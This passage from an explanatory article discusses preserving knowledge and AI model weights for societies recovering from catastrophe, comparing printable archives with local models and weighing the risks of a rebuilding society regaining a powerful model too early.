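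Other projects leave AI out, such as Lifeboat Foundation's *InfoPreserver*, which describes a collection of printable documents in six levels, from survival through restoring power and basic industry to advanced science. Each volunteer would keep a complete digital copy and a way to generate electricity, and print as much as they could. The foundation estimates the collection at about 1 TB, the same size as the example model, but the documents need only a screen or a printer, while the model needs 1 TB of working memory. If each page takes up 100 KB, printing everything would take ten million pages, or 20,000 books of 500 pages, so most groups would have to choose which documents to print.

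Written knowledge of any kind is unlikely to be enough. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion, who described military training in survival without equipment, warned that people who have only read about a skill usually fail the first time they try it. Willison has also quoted the novelist Neal Stephenson's worry that students who use ChatGPT for everything will end up "utterly dependent on technologies that they don’t understand". Survivors who relied on a model in the same way would be in serious trouble when the laptop running it broke. A model would be most useful in its first few years, if survivors learned from it and wrote down what they learned.

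Using a local model also takes practice. In Conffab's *AI After an Apocalypse*, an Australian programmer describes running models on his laptop on trains with a poor signal. A laptop with 32 GB of memory could run models of up to 27 billion parameters. One of his programs stopped opening, the laptop grew hot and loud, and some small models got stuck repeatedly questioning their own output. He recommends simple tools that owners can repair themselves.

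### Regaining powerful AI too soon

An archived frontier model might also harm the society that recovered it. That society's courts, laboratories and safety researchers might be too weak to manage a powerful system, and whoever restored the only working copy could gain great power over everyone else. The companies that now guard against theft, watch for misuse and update the safeguards would be gone, so someone who found the archive in 80 years would need only a camera, a computer and, if the files were encrypted, a key.

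How serious this is depends on how much the weights would speed up rebuilding. They would save a society the cost of training a model, but it would still need a computer to run the model on. With 1990 technology, 1 TB of memory would have cost about $100 million. Reading the weights from a single hard disk instead, at about 1 MB a second, the model would have taken nine hours to produce one token.

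By 2010, the same memory cost perhaps $20,000, and a large server could have run the model at around three tokens a second. A society that had recovered to 2010-level computing could therefore use a 2026 model as soon as it found one. Originally, people took about 15 more years to get from that level to such a model. With the archive, the society would lose those years, which it could otherwise have used to learn how to handle weaker systems.

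However, a rebuilding society would have urgent uses for the model, especially in medicine and engineering, and might decide that its help was worth the danger. Withholding one company's archive would also achieve little if downloaded copies of Kimi K3 survived on other people's drives.

Some people who work on AI risk have suggested storing alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, so that survivors can continue it before they rebuild advanced computers. A developer could print this research, its own safety tests and a plain account of the model's known dangers on the first frames of each reel in its archive, without encryption, and seal the weights that follow. People could then read the warnings with a magnifying glass, decades before they had a computer that could run the model.
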